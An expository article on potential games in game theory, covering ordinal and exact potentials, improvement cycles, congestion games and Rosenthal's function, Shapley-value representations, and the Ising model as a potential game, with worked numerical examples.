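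The finite improvement property does not guarantee an ordinal potential. The previous section's 2×2 game with an indifferent column player, which Monderer and Shapley call G₁, has the property but no ordinal potential. The counting method above gives this game the same generalised ordinal potential as before, with values 0, 1, 2 and 3.

A weak improvement cycle is a closed path on which no mover loses and at least one gains. Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, show that a game with countably many profiles has an ordinal potential if and only if it has no weak improvement cycle. For a finite game without such a cycle, one ordinal potential is P(s), the number of profiles, including s, from which players can reach s without any mover losing. If a player is indifferent between s and t, the same profiles lead to both, so P(s) = P(t). If the player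 gains by moving from s to t, every profile that leads to s also leads to t. P(t) is larger because it also counts t, which cannot lead back to s without completing a weak improvement cycle.

When there are uncountably many profiles, Voorneveld and Norde need a further condition on how the profiles are ordered. An ordinal potential has to represent this order by real numbers, and some orders on uncountable sets cannot be represented that way. In *A potential approach for ordinal games*, Norde and Patrone drop the assumption of countability by allowing the potential to be a ranking of profiles that need not correspond to numbers.

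Cycles are harder to rule out in smooth games, where there are infinitely many paths to check. Monderer and Shapley wrote that they knew of no useful test for ordinal potentials like the one for exact potentials. *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives a partial test, which looks for improvement cycles close to an equilibrium. The test applies to interior equilibria, where every player's strategy lies strictly inside their interval.

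The first result is that if a smooth game has a generalised ordinal potential, no two players' cross derivatives can have opposite signs at such an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 wants to choose a higher number when player 2 does, but player 2 wants to choose a lower number when player 1 chooses a higher one. In a small rectangle centred on the equilibrium, player 1 gains by moving to the high side when player 2 is on the high side. Player 2 then gains by moving to the low side, player 1 gains by following, and player 2 gains by moving back up, which completes the same cycle as in matching pennies.

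One of Ewerhart's applications is to contests with unequal stakes. In a simple version, two players spend x₁ and x₂ to win a prize worth V₁ to player 1 and V₂ to player 2, and each player's probability of winning is their share of the total spending. Player 1's cross derivative is V₁(x₁ − x₂)/(x₁ + x₂)³, and player 2's is V₂(x₂ − x₁)/(x₁ + x₂)³. In equilibrium, the player who values the prize more spends more, so the two derivatives have opposite signs and the game has no generalised ordinal potential.

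With three or more players, Ewerhart finds a stricter condition. If none of the cross derivatives is zero at an interior equilibrium, there must be positive weights that make them equal for every pair of players. The game therefore has to pass the test for a weighted potential at that point, although not elsewhere. For three players, if mᵢⱼ stands for ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, this implies

m₁₂ × m₂₃ × m₃₁ = m₂₁ × m₃₂ × m₁₃.

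Without the condition on zero derivatives, Ewerhart's test would wrongly reject some games that have an ordinal potential. If u₁ = −(x₁ + x₂)² and u₂ = −(x₁ + x₂)⁶, both players want x₁ + x₂ to be as close to zero as possible, so u₁ is an ordinal potential. But at equilibrium the cross derivatives are −2 and 0, which no positive weights can make equal. Ewerhart's conditions can only rule a potential out, because a game that meets them may still have an improvement cycle somewhere else.

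### How rare potential games are

A 2×2 game has four profiles and two players, so it has eight payoffs. The four-profile test imposes one equation on them, so the exact potential games form a seven-dimensional subspace. A 3×3 game has 18 payoffs, and the test imposes four independent equations, which leaves 14 dimensions.

In general, p players with n strategies each have pnᵖ payoffs, and the exact potential games have

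nᵖ + pnᵖ⁻¹ − 1

dimensions. This follows from the form uᵢ = P + dᵢ(s₋ᵢ). P has nᵖ values, and each of the p externality terms has nᵖ⁻¹. We subtract one because adding a constant to P and subtracting it from every dᵢ leaves the payoffs unchanged.

If we draw the payoffs independently from a continuous distribution, even one equation has zero probability of holding exactly, so a random game almost never has an exact potential. An ordinal potential only requires the absence of certain cycles, which can easily happen by chance. In a 2×2 game, each player compares their two strategies against each of the other player's, which makes four comparisons. Each is equally likely to go either way, and ties have zero probability. Of the 16 equally likely patterns, only two form a cycle, one in each direction, so 14/16 = 7/8 of these games have an ordinal potential. (That exact potential games also fill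 seven of eight dimensions is a coincidence.)

For larger games, we can count the ways to direct every possible switch towards the mover's preferred profile without creating a cycle. Harborth's *Acyclic orientations of Hamming graph (K_n) x (K_n)* gives the counts for two players with up to four strategies each. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the counts for players with two strategies each in *Number of acyclic orientations of the edges of an n-dimensional cube*. Dividing each count by the number of possible combinations of rankings gives the share in the last column.

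| Players | Strategies each | Payoffs | Dimensions filled by exact potential games | Share of random games with an ordinal potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 14 | 41% |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 23 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 19 | 45% |
| 4 | 2 | 64 | 47 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 160 | 111 | 0.004% |

The share falls so quickly because the number of possible cycles grows quickly. With ten players and two strategies each, there are 256 loops in which only the first two players move, one for each combination of the other players' choices. Each loop has a 1/8 chance of being a cycle, so the chance that none is a cycle is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or less than one in 10¹⁴.

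*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to prove a general bound. Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share with no cycle of best replies is at most e^(−cn2ⁿ), where n is now the number of players and c is a positive constant. Games with an ordinal potential are at least as rare, because they have no improvement cycles of any kind.

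These figures are for games with arbitrary payoffs. Economic models usually have much more structure. In the oligopoly with linear demand, for example, every pair of firms passes the test for the same reason.

Players can also reach a pure equilibrium in some games without a potential. In a weakly acyclic game, from every profile, at least one improvement path leads to a pure equilibrium, although other improvement paths may cycle. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, shows that these are exactly the games with a weak potential, a function that increases along at least one such path from each profile but not necessarily along all of them. Weakly acyclic games include every finite game in which players move in turn and can see all earlier moves.

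Unlike potential games, weakly acyclic games are common. Johnston and colleagues show that if there are enough players relative to the number of strategies, then in almost all games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, players can reach every pure equilibrium by a path of best replies from any profile that is not an equilibrium. This property is stronger than weak acyclicity. In a companion paper, *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026), they fix the number of players and show that as the number of strategies grows, the share of games without this property approaches about 1.3% for three players and 0.002% for four.

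By contrast, among two-player games that have a pure equilibrium, the share in which best replies can lead from every profile to a pure equilibrium goes to zero as the number of strategies grows. If players may also make improving switches that are not best replies, the share goes to one.

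## Shared resources and shared terms: how every exact potential game can be written

A game with random payoffs almost never has an exact potential, but Rosenthal's congestion games always have one. In these games, players affect each other only by using the same resources. Each player chooses one of their permitted sets of resources, such as the roads that make up a route from home to work. When k players use resource r, each incurs a cost of cᵣ(k), and a player's total cost is the sum over the resources in their set. The cost of a resource can rise with k, as on a busy road, or fall, as when users split a fixed fee.

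Rosenthal's function takes each resource in turn and adds its cost with one user, its cost with two users, and so on, up to the current number of users nᵣ:

R(s) = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + ⋯ + cᵣ(nᵣ)].

Since R tracks costs, the exact potential is P = −R.

For example, suppose three drivers each choose between roads A and B. If k drivers choose the same road, the cost to each of them is 2k on A and k + 3 on B.

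| Drivers on A | Cost to each driver on A | Cost to each driver on B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 |
| 3 | 6 | – | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 |

If everyone starts on B, the first driver to switch to A lowers their cost from 6 to 2, and R falls by the same 4, from 15 to 11. The second lowers their cost from 5 to 4, and R falls by 1. The third would raise their cost from 4 to 6, and R would rise by 2. The equilibria are therefore the three profiles with two drivers on A and one on B.

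The same thing happens in every congestion game. When a driver leaves a road with k users, that road's sum loses the term c(k), which was the driver's delay there. When a driver joins a road with k users, the sum gains c(k + 1), which is the driver's new delay there. Roads on both the old and the new route keep the same number of users, so their terms don't change. We can treat whoever moves as the last to arrive because the sum doesn't depend on the order in which the drivers arrived.

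### Trucks and personal costs

The order in which players arrive can affect the sum of their costs on arrival if some add more traffic than others. Suppose a car adds 1 unit of traffic to a road and a truck adds 2. If the cost per unit is c(x) when the total load is x, the car's cost is c(x) and the truck's is 2c(x). When c(x) = x, the order doesn't affect the sum, which is 7 either way. If the car arrives first, its cost on arrival is 1 and the truck's is 2 × 3 = 6. If the truck arrives first, its cost on arrival is 2 × 2 = 4 and the car's is 3.

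With c(x) = x², the totals for the two orders are 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 and 2 × 4 + 9 = 17. Both orders lead from an empty road to a shared one, so if both drivers could also stay at home, the different totals would mean that the game has no exact potential.

Tobias Harks, Max Klimm and Rolf Möhring proved that only affine cost functions, c(x) = ax + b, guarantee an exact potential in every congestion game with weighted players. Exponential functions, c(x) = ae^(φx) + b with the same φ for every resource, guarantee a weighted potential. Harks and Klimm then showed that a set of continuous cost functions guarantees a pure equilibrium in every weighted congestion game only if the functions are all affine or all exponential with the same φ. The same condition applies even if there are only three players. With two players, other cost functions also work. For example, a car and a truck that choose between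 roads with costs proportional to x² always have a pure equilibrium.

Personal costs create a different problem. In the next example, two drivers choose among three roads, and each driver has their own costs for driving alone and for sharing a road.

| | A alone | A shared | B alone | B shared | C alone | C shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| **Driver 2** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

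If both start on B, they can go round in a circle while each move saves the mover 1:

| Mover | Switch | Mover's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | B → C | 5 → 4 |
| Driver 2 | B → A | 2 → 1 |
| Driver 1 | C → A | 4 → 3 |
| Driver 2 | A → C | 5 → 4 |
| Driver 1 | A → B | 2 → 1 |
| Driver 2 | C → B | 4 → 3 |

The game therefore lacks even a generalised ordinal potential. It still has an equilibrium, with driver 1 on B and driver 2 on A. Milchtaich proved in 1996 that a pure equilibrium always exists if each player picks a single resource and costs never fall as more players use it, even when the costs are personal. With both personal costs and unequal weights, three players choosing among three roads may have no pure equilibrium.

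### Every exact potential game as a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley proved in their 1996 paper the converse of Rosenthal's result, that every finite game with an exact potential is a congestion game once its strategies are relabeled. One way to show this is to split each payoff into uᵢ(s) = P(s) + dᵢ(s₋ᵢ) and build resources for each part.

We represent P with one resource for each profile t. A player uses this resource whenever their strategy matches their strategy in t, so t is the only profile at which everyone uses it. The resource gives each user P(t) if everyone uses it, and nothing otherwise. At any profile, each player therefore receives exactly the value of P at that profile from these resources.

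To represent the externality term dᵢ, we create one resource for each combination t₋ᵢ of the other players' strategies. Player i always uses this resource, and each other player uses it exactly when their strategy differs from the one they have in t₋ᵢ. Player i is therefore the only user exactly when the others play t₋ᵢ. The resource gives a payoff of dᵢ(t₋ᵢ) to a single user and zero to each user when there are two or more.

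For the 1996 prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone defector gets 9 and a lone cooperator 0, this gives eight resources:

| Row player uses it when | Column player uses it when | Payoff to each user |
|---|---|---|
| defecting | defecting | 4 if both use it |
| defecting | cooperating | 3 if both use it |
| cooperating | defecting | 3 if both use it |
| cooperating | cooperating | 0 |
| always | cooperating | −3 if only one uses it |
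| always | defecting | 6 if only one uses it |
| cooperating | always | −3 if only one uses it |
| defecting | always | 6 if only one uses it |

When only the row player defects, for example, both players receive 3 from the second resource. The row player gains 6 from being alone on the sixth, and the column player loses 3 from being alone on the seventh, so their payoffs are 9 and 0, as they should be.

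The construction uses eight resources to describe eight payoffs, so it doesn't shorten the description. In general, a game with p players and n strategies each needs nᵖ + pnᵖ⁻¹ resources, or 6,144 for ten players with two strategies each. If those ten players are drivers choosing between two ordinary roads, 20 numbers describe the whole game by giving the travel time on each road for each possible number of users. The construction also starts from P, so it can't help anyone find a potential.

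The theorem is still useful because any result proved for congestion games with arbitrary costs also holds for every finite exact potential game. But the invented resources yield a payoff only when a particular number of players use them, so results that require costs to rise steadily with use do not carry over in this way.

### Terms shared by groups

We can also write the three-driver game in terms of charges on single drivers and on pairs. With k drivers on road A, each pays 2k, which is 2 plus another 2 for every other driver on the road. We can treat the second part as a shared charge of 2 for each pair of drivers on A, which both members pay in full. On road B, each driver pays 4, and each pair shares a charge of 1 in the same way.

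R counts every charge once. With two drivers on A, it is 2 + 2 for their own use, 2 for the pair, and 4 for the driver on B, which makes 10. The total cost to the drivers is 12, because two people pay the pair's charge. (The total is also 12 with only one driver on A, where R is 11, so R and total cost can rank profiles differently.)

Ui (2000), in *A Shapley value representation of potential games*, proved a result that allows every exact potential game to be written like this. For each group S of players, let ζ_S be a term that depends only on the strategies of the group's members. A game has an exact potential if and only if one can choose these terms so that

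uᵢ(s) = the sum of ζ_S(s) over all groups S that include player i.

The potential is then the sum of ζ_S(s) over all groups, with each term counted once.

Such a sum is a potential. When player i switches strategy, the terms for groups without i stay the same, and player i receives all the others in full, so uᵢ and P change by the same amount. The converse again starts from uᵢ = P + dᵢ. The group of all players gets the term P + Σⱼ dⱼ, and the group of everyone except j gets the term −dⱼ, which depends only on the strategies of that group's members. Player i belongs to all these groups except the one that leaves out i, so the other players' externality terms cancel in i's payoff, leaving P + dᵢ.

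In the dilemma, this gives each player a term of 3 for defecting or −6 for cooperating. The pair's term is −2 if both defect, 6 if only one does and 12 if both cooperate. A player who defects gets 3 − 2 = 1 against a defector and 3 + 6 = 9 against a cooperator.

Sandholm obtains shared terms directly from the payoffs by splitting a game into components, one for each group of "active" players, and averaging over everyone else's choices. A game has an exact potential if and only if all the active players in each component have the same payoff function. When they do, these shared functions add up to P. The reduced tables in the previous section came from the component in which both players are active.

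Writing P as a sum of terms is most useful when each player interacts with only a few others. Suppose the players form a network and each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and their neighbours'. *Graphical potential games* (2014) proves that P is then a sum of local terms, one for each clique, which is a group whose members are all neighbours of one another. If i and j are not neighbours, player i's gain from switching cannot depend on what j does, so no term has to combine their choices. In a chain of 100 players, P can be written with terms only for single players and the 99 linked pairs.

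The proof uses the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which is about random variables on a network. If each variable depends directly only on its neighbours and every combination of values is possible, the logarithm of the joint probability is a sum of terms, one for each clique. *Separable games* (2020) instead derives the Hammersley–Clifford theorem from a result about potential games.

### The Shapley value

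The Shapley value in the title of Ui's paper is a rule for dividing what a group produces. In a cooperative game, each group S of players has a worth v(S), the amount its members can produce together. A player's Shapley value is the worth they add when the players arrive one at a time, averaged over all orders of arrival.

Suppose Ann can produce 4 alone, Bob can produce nothing alone, and together they can produce 10. Ann adds 4 if she arrives first and 10 if she arrives second, so her Shapley value is 7. Bob adds nothing if he arrives first and 6 if he arrives second, so his is 3.

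*Potential, Value, and Consistency* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1989) derives the same division in a different way. It looks for a function H that gives every cooperative game a single number, chosen so that if each player is paid the amount by which H would fall if they left, the payments add up to exactly what the whole group produces. The paper proves that only one such function exists, given that H is zero when there are no players, and that the payments are the Shapley values. For Ann and Bob, H is 4 with Ann alone, 0 with Bob alone and 7 with both. H would fall by 7 if Ann left and by 3 if Bob left, so Ann is paid 7 and Bob is paid 3.

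*Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities* (2024) describes H as the expected total worth when the players split into groups at random in a certain way. Ann and Bob are equally likely to work together or separately, so H is ½ × 10 + ½ × (4 + 0) = 7.

In 1996, Monderer and Shapley used participation games to connect this function to their own potential. In a simple version, each player decides whether to take part. Those who take part divide the worth of their group in full according to some rule, and the others get nothing. A player who joins gains their share, so an exact potential has to rise by that amount. Since the shares add up to the group's worth, the potential has to be Mas-Colell and Hart's H. The Shapley value is therefore the only such rule that gives an exact potential for every cooperative game.

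Equal division fails for Ann and Bob. If Ann joins first, the gains along the path are 4 and 5, which add up to 9. If Bob joins first, they are 0 and 5, which add up to 5.

Ui's theorem extends the connection to all finite games. A game has an exact potential if and only if, at every profile s, the players' payoffs are the Shapley values of some cooperative game vₛ in which a group's worth depends only on its members' strategies. Without that last condition, every finite game would qualify, since any list of payoffs is the Shapley value of some cooperative game. The potential at s is the value of H for vₛ. In the dilemma, a single defector is worth 3 and two defectors together are worth 2, which the Shapley value splits into 1 each.

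Some economic models have potentials for this reason. *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (Ui, 1998) gives the example of a model by Oliver Hart and John Moore, in which people invest before they bargain over what their investments produce. Hart and Moore assume that the bargaining gives each person their Shapley value.

### Rules for sharing costs and revenue

The designer of a system can sometimes choose how its users share costs or revenue. Suppose players choose sets of resources, as in a congestion game, but the worth of a resource can depend on which players use it, as well as on how many. A sharing rule divides the worth of each resource among its users.

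A poor choice of rule can leave the players without a pure equilibrium. For example, Lee and Kim might each choose one of two identical resources, each of which produces 3 if Lee uses it and nothing if only Kim does. If users split the worth equally, Kim gets 1.5 by joining Lee and nothing otherwise, while Lee gets 3 alone and 1.5 with Kim. Kim therefore always wants to join Lee, and Lee always wants to be alone, as in matching pennies. Under the Shapley value, Kim gets nothing from either resource and has no reason to follow Lee.

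*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) identifies which sharing rules always guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium. The functions that give each resource's worth are fixed, and the guarantee must hold for any number of resources and whatever sets of them the players may choose. Only generalised weighted Shapley values, which can give players unequal weights and rank them in priority classes, meet this requirement. Earlier work had shown this only for one worst-case worth function and for rules that pay out exactly what each resource produces. The 2014 theorem covers any worth functions and also rules that pay out more or less than the worth. Such a rule must be a generalised weighted Shapley value of the amounts it actually pays out.

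All these rules produce weighted potential games or a slight variation of them. (With priority classes, the potential is a list of numbers, one for each class.) Many games without a potential also have pure equilibria, as the random games in the previous section showed, but a designer who needs a pure equilibrium guaranteed for every possible strategy set cannot use them.

The designer could use the marginal contribution rule, which gives each user the amount by which the resource's worth would fall if they left. The total worth is then an exact potential, and computing each payment takes only two evaluations of the worth function. But the payments may not add up to the resource's worth. Ann would receive 10 and Bob 6, although the resource is worth only 10. The Shapley value pays out exactly 10, but computing it can require a number of marginal contributions that grows exponentially with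 the number of users.

The theorem depends on requiring a pure equilibrium in every game. For some coverage problems where each player may choose only one resource, Marden and Wierman had already found another rule that divides exactly each resource's worth among its users and always gives a pure equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues leave open how much freedom players must have in choosing resources before the theorem applies.

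### Very many small players

In a city with many drivers, one more or less hardly affects the traffic. We can see how this changes Rosenthal's sum by replacing each of the three drivers with m smaller ones, who each add 1/m to the traffic, and weighting each small driver's cost by 1/m. With two thirds of the traffic on A, the sum is 7.5 + 2.5/m. It is 10 for the original three drivers and 7.75 for thirty, and it approaches 7.5 as m grows.

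In the limit, the sum becomes an integral. If x is the amount of traffic on A, out of a total of 3, then

R(x) = ∫₀ˣ 2z dz + ∫₀³⁻ˣ (z + 3) dz.

The derivative is 2x − (6 − x), the cost of road A minus the cost of road B. R is lowest at x = 2, where the two costs are equal and no driver gains by changing roads. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten used an integral of this kind to study road traffic in 1956, well before Rosenthal's paper.

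Other games with large populations can have potentials too. Let xᵢ be the amount of the population choosing strategy i, and Fᵢ(x) the payoff to that strategy. In William Sandholm's original 2001 definition, a function f is a potential if its partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is Fᵢ(x) for every strategy i. When payoffs are smooth, a potential exists if and only if, for every pair of strategies i and j, newcomers choosing j affect the payoff to i as much as newcomers choosing i affect the payoff to j.

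This test relies on newcomers, and a population of fixed size has none. One strategy can gain followers only when another loses them, so applying the test requires inventing payoffs for populations of other sizes, and the result can depend on which payoffs one invents. In Sandholm's example, members of two populations meet at random to play an ordinary game with an exact potential. The most obvious extension of the payoffs fails the test because of the externality terms, but another passes.

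Sandholm (2009), in *Large Population Potential Games*, therefore asks only that f record the differences between payoffs:

∂f/∂xⱼ − ∂f/∂xᵢ = Fⱼ(x) − Fᵢ(x) for any two strategies i and j open to the same population.

This needs payoffs only for populations of the actual size. It also shows that a single population with two strategies always has a potential if payoffs are continuous, since one number describes the population and we can integrate the payoff difference with respect to it.

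Milchtaich (2024) proves in *Potential in Population Games* that any local maximum of a population's potential is an equilibrium. In a game where a few players choose numbers, a local maximum may not be an equilibrium, because a player might gain by jumping to a distant number where the potential is higher. In a large population, a single driver who switches to a different road barely changes overall traffic, so the potential near the current state determines whether the driver gains. If the potential is also concave, as −R is when costs rise with traffic, every equilibrium is a global maximum.

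Improvement paths become curves along which only a small part of the population switches in any short period. Milchtaich shows that the switchers' gains, integrated along a curve, equal the difference in potential between its two ends. As with ordinary improvement paths, several curves can start at the same point, depending on who switches first.

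## The Ising model: energy as a potential with its sign reversed

The Ising model is a game whose shared terms involve only single players and pairs. Wilhelm Lenz proposed it as a simple model of ferromagnetism, the magnetism of iron, and his student Ernst Ising studied the version with the atoms in a line. Each atom has a spin that points either up (+1) or down (−1). We can treat each spin as a player with two strategies, although it has no goals. The magnet's energy is then an exact potential with its sign reversed.

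Two sets of numbers describe the model. The field hᵢ is an outside influence on spin i, which favours +1 if hᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures spin j's influence on spin i. A positive coupling favours equal spins, and a negative one favours opposite spins. Let player i receive

uᵢ(s) = sᵢ(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other players. Physicists call the expression in brackets the local field. Player i does best by choosing the sign of the local field, and is indifferent if it is zero.

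These payoffs can also describe people choosing between two standards. Szabó and Borsos give the examples of metres and yards, driving on the left or the right, and Windows and Linux. Here hᵢ is person i's own preference, and Jᵢⱼ is how much person i cares about matching person j.

### Flipping one spin

The energy of the whole system is

H(s) = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σ hᵢsᵢ,

where the first sum counts each pair of spins once. The minus signs are there because physical systems settle towards low energy.

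Suppose the couplings are symmetric, so that Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, and spin i flips from sᵢ to −sᵢ. Player i's payoff was sᵢ times the local field and is now minus that amount, so it changes by

Δuᵢ = −2sᵢ(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ).

In the energy, only the terms that contain sᵢ change. Together they equal −sᵢ(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ), so the flip changes H by

ΔH = +2sᵢ(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ).

Therefore Δuᵢ = −ΔH, and P = −H is an exact potential.

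As with the charges that pairs of drivers share, both players receive the term Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, so it appears twice in the sum of the payoffs but only once in P. The energy is therefore −P, not minus the sum of the payoffs.

The difference can change which profile ranks highest. Suppose two players each have a field of 1 and their coupling is −0.75, so the fields favour + for both players but the coupling favours opposite choices.

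| Profile | Potential | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| (+, −) or (−, +) | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| (−, −) | −2 − 0.75 = −2.75 | −2 − 1.5 = −3.5 |

Both players choose + because each player's own preference outweighs the coupling, but their total payoff would be higher if one of them chose −.

### Two players who disagree

Let the fields be h = (2, −1) and the coupling J = 3. Player 1 prefers +, player 2 prefers −, and both care more about matching. The potential is P = 2s₁ − s₂ + 3s₁s₂.

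| | Player 2: + | Player 2: − |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: +** | 5, 2 (P = 4) | −1, −2 (P = 0) |
| **Player 1: −** | −5, −4 (P = −6) | 1, 4 (P = 2) |

The two equilibria are (+, +) and (−, −). From (+, −), for example, player 2 can gain 4 by switching to +, which raises P from 0 to 4, or player 1 can gain 2 by switching to −, which raises P from 0 to 2. The potential maximiser is (+, +), which player 1 prefers.

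The coupling adds 3 to the potential at both equilibria, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. That difference is 2(h₁ + h₂) = 2, and (+, +) has the higher potential because player 1's preference is stronger than player 2's. But the coupling does determine whether there are two equilibria. If J were 1.5, player 1 would choose + whatever player 2 did, and (+, +) would be the only equilibrium.

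### Unequal influence

The derivation relied on symmetric couplings, which are also necessary for an exact potential. If players 1 and 2 start at (+, +), and player 1 flips, player 2 flips, and both then flip back in the same order, the movers' payoff changes add up to 4(J₂₁ − J₁₂). The fields cancel because each player moves once in each direction. With an exact potential, this sum must be zero because the players return to where they started, so J₁₂ = J₂₁. The same calculation applies to any pair in a larger group while the others stay put, so an exact potential exists if and only if Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ for every pair.

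In *Ising model versus normal form game*, Galam and Walliser (2010) compare a pair of spins with 2×2 games. They note that physicists usually take couplings to be symmetric because action and reaction are equal. People's influence on each other need not be symmetric. Matching pennies is the extreme case, with J₁₂ = 1, J₂₁ = −1 and no fields. Player 1 receives s₁s₂ and wants to match, while player 2 receives −s₁s₂ and wants to differ.

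If we put unequal couplings into the formula for the energy anyway, only their average survives, since s₁s₂ and s₂s₁ are the same product. For matching pennies the average is zero. The formula gives the same energy at every profile, although some player can always gain 2 by flipping. With couplings of 3 and 1, the average is 2, so each flip changes the energy by 4 while the mover's payoff changes by 6 or 2. The energy then goes in the right direction by the wrong amount. (This game has a weighted potential, as we saw earlier.)

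Strong fields can stop the cycle in matching pennies. If both players also have a field of 2, each does best by choosing + whatever the other does. The game still has no exact potential, but s₁ + s₂ is an ordinal potential. Galam and Walliser show that when the couplings have opposite signs, the game lacks a pure equilibrium only if each coupling is stronger than the field of the player it acts on.

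Physicists also study spins with unequal couplings, called nonreciprocal couplings. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) explains that such a model can't be defined by its energy, because the energy depends only on the symmetric part of the couplings. Physicists instead specify how likely each spin is to flip in each state.

*Dynamical phase transitions in the nonreciprocal Ising model* (2024) puts two spins, one of type A and one of type B, at every site of a lattice. Neighbouring spins of the same type influence each other equally, but the two spins at a site do not. Each spin's dynamics depend on its own "selfish energy", which is minus the payoff uᵢ defined above. *Kinetic Random-Field Nonreciprocal Ising Model* (2025) makes the two couplings at each site equal in size and opposite in sign, and adds a random field. The two players at each site then play matching pennies with each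 other and also gain from matching neighbours of their own type.

### Frustration

Even when a potential exists, the players' wishes may be impossible to satisfy all at once. Suppose three players each want to differ from both of the others, so that every coupling is −1, and there are no fields. Then

P = −(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃).

With only two strategies, at least two of the three players must choose the same one, a situation physicists call frustration. If all three match, P is −3. If one player differs from the other two, two pairs differ and one matches, so P is 1, its highest value.

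All six profiles with P = 1 are equilibria. At (+, +, −), player 3 differs from both others and would lose 4 by switching. Players 1 and 2 each match one player and differ from the other, so they are indifferent. If player 1 switches, the profile becomes (−, +, −), where P is still 1 and players 1 and 3 are indifferent. The players can pass through all six profiles in this way and return to the first, but unlike in matching pennies, nobody gains at any step.

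A loop of players is frustrated when an odd number of its couplings are negative, because at least one pair must then be dissatisfied. Satisfying every pair would require the choices to change sign an odd number of times around the loop, but they must change an even number of times to return to the first player's choice. Four players in a square who all want to differ from their neighbours can do so by alternating between + and −. If one pair wants to differ and the other three want to match, the square is frustrated.

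On a triangular lattice with negative couplings, every triangle is frustrated, and the number of profiles that tie for the highest potential grows exponentially with the number of players. In materials called spin glasses, the couplings are randomly positive or negative. These materials can settle into many different patterns, and finding a stable one can be computationally hard.

### Many local peaks

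Large networks can have many equilibria even without frustration. Suppose each player on a large square grid has four neighbours, and every field and every coupling between neighbours is 1. The potential is highest when everyone chooses +. But if everyone chooses −, each player's local field is 1 − 4 = −3, so nobody wants to switch.

Now suppose the players in a 2×2 block play + and everyone else still plays −. Each player in the block has two + neighbours and two − neighbours, so their local field is 1 and they stay at +. A player next to the block has one + neighbour and three − neighbours, so their local field is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 and they stay at −.

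The same is true of any rectangle at least two players wide, and of many rectangles at once if no − player has two + neighbours. The number of equilibria therefore grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Compared with a grid where everyone chooses −, an L×L block of + players changes the potential by 2L² − 8L. The first term comes from the fields and the second from the 4L mismatched pairs around the edge. A 5×5 block raises the potential by 10, but it can't grow if players only make moves that benefit them. To extend one side, a player next to the block would first have to lose 2, after which the others along that side would gain 2 each by following.

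Hopfield networks use such local peaks to store patterns. In these simple neural networks, each neuron takes the sign of its local field, and designers choose the couplings so that the patterns to be stored are local minima of the energy. *Neural networks and games* (2026) shows that a Hopfield network with symmetric couplings has the same unilateral incentives as a two-strategy game with a quadratic exact potential, meaning one built from single spins and products of two spins. The network's stable patterns are therefore the game's pure equilibria.

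### The prisoner's dilemma in spins

Galam and Walliser tested how far the analogy goes by listing the patterns of best replies that a 2×2 game can have. There are 15, counting games that differ only in their strategy labels as the same. An Ising game can produce all of them, provided its couplings are allowed to be unequal.

The Ising model can't produce a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players have the same field h and coupling J, and + is the better choice for each whatever the other does. Then h > |J|. At (+, +) each player receives h + J, which is positive, and at (−, −) each receives J − h, which is negative. Both players are therefore better off at the equilibrium than if they both switched, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would be worse off.

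Galam and Walliser close this gap with one more term, kᵢsⱼ, which depends only on the other player's spin. With + for defecting and − for cooperating, the payoffs of the 1996 prisoner's dilemma are

uᵢ = 4 + sᵢ − 0.5sᵢsⱼ − 3.5sⱼ.

So h = 1, J = −0.5 and k = −3.5. For example, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 + 1 + 0.5 + 3.5 = 9, and the cooperator gets 4 − 1 + 0.5 − 3.5 = 0.

The last term carries the harm that a defector does to the other player. When player j switches from − to +, the term lowers player i's payoff by 7. (The total loss is 8 if player i is defecting and 6 if they are cooperating, because the coupling adds 1 to the loss in the first case and takes 1 off in the second.) But the term doesn't change when player i switches, so it drops out of the potential, which is

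P = s₁ + s₂ − 0.5s₁s₂.

Its values are the ones that Sandholm's averages gave.

Galam and Walliser concluded that no single energy function exists once a game includes the extra term kᵢsⱼ. They divided each player's whole payoff by that player's spin to find the local field, then checked whether both local fields could come from one function. But this division works only for terms that contain the player's own spin. Flipping player i's spin leaves kᵢsⱼ unchanged, so the term adds nothing to the local field, which is still hᵢ + Jsⱼ. The energy therefore exists and is the same as without the term. It lacks the information needed to compare the players' payoffs across profiles, so we can't tell from it that both would prefer mutual cooperation.

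We can write any 2×2 game in this form. Each player's payoff has four numbers: a constant, a field, a coupling and the term k. That makes eight for the game, and requiring equal couplings leaves the seven dimensions we counted earlier. The energy contains only three of the seven, namely the two fields and the shared coupling. For some of the games discussed so far, the numbers are:

| Game | + means | h | J | k |
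|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs 7, 6, 1 and 0 | Defect | 0.5 | 0 | −3 |
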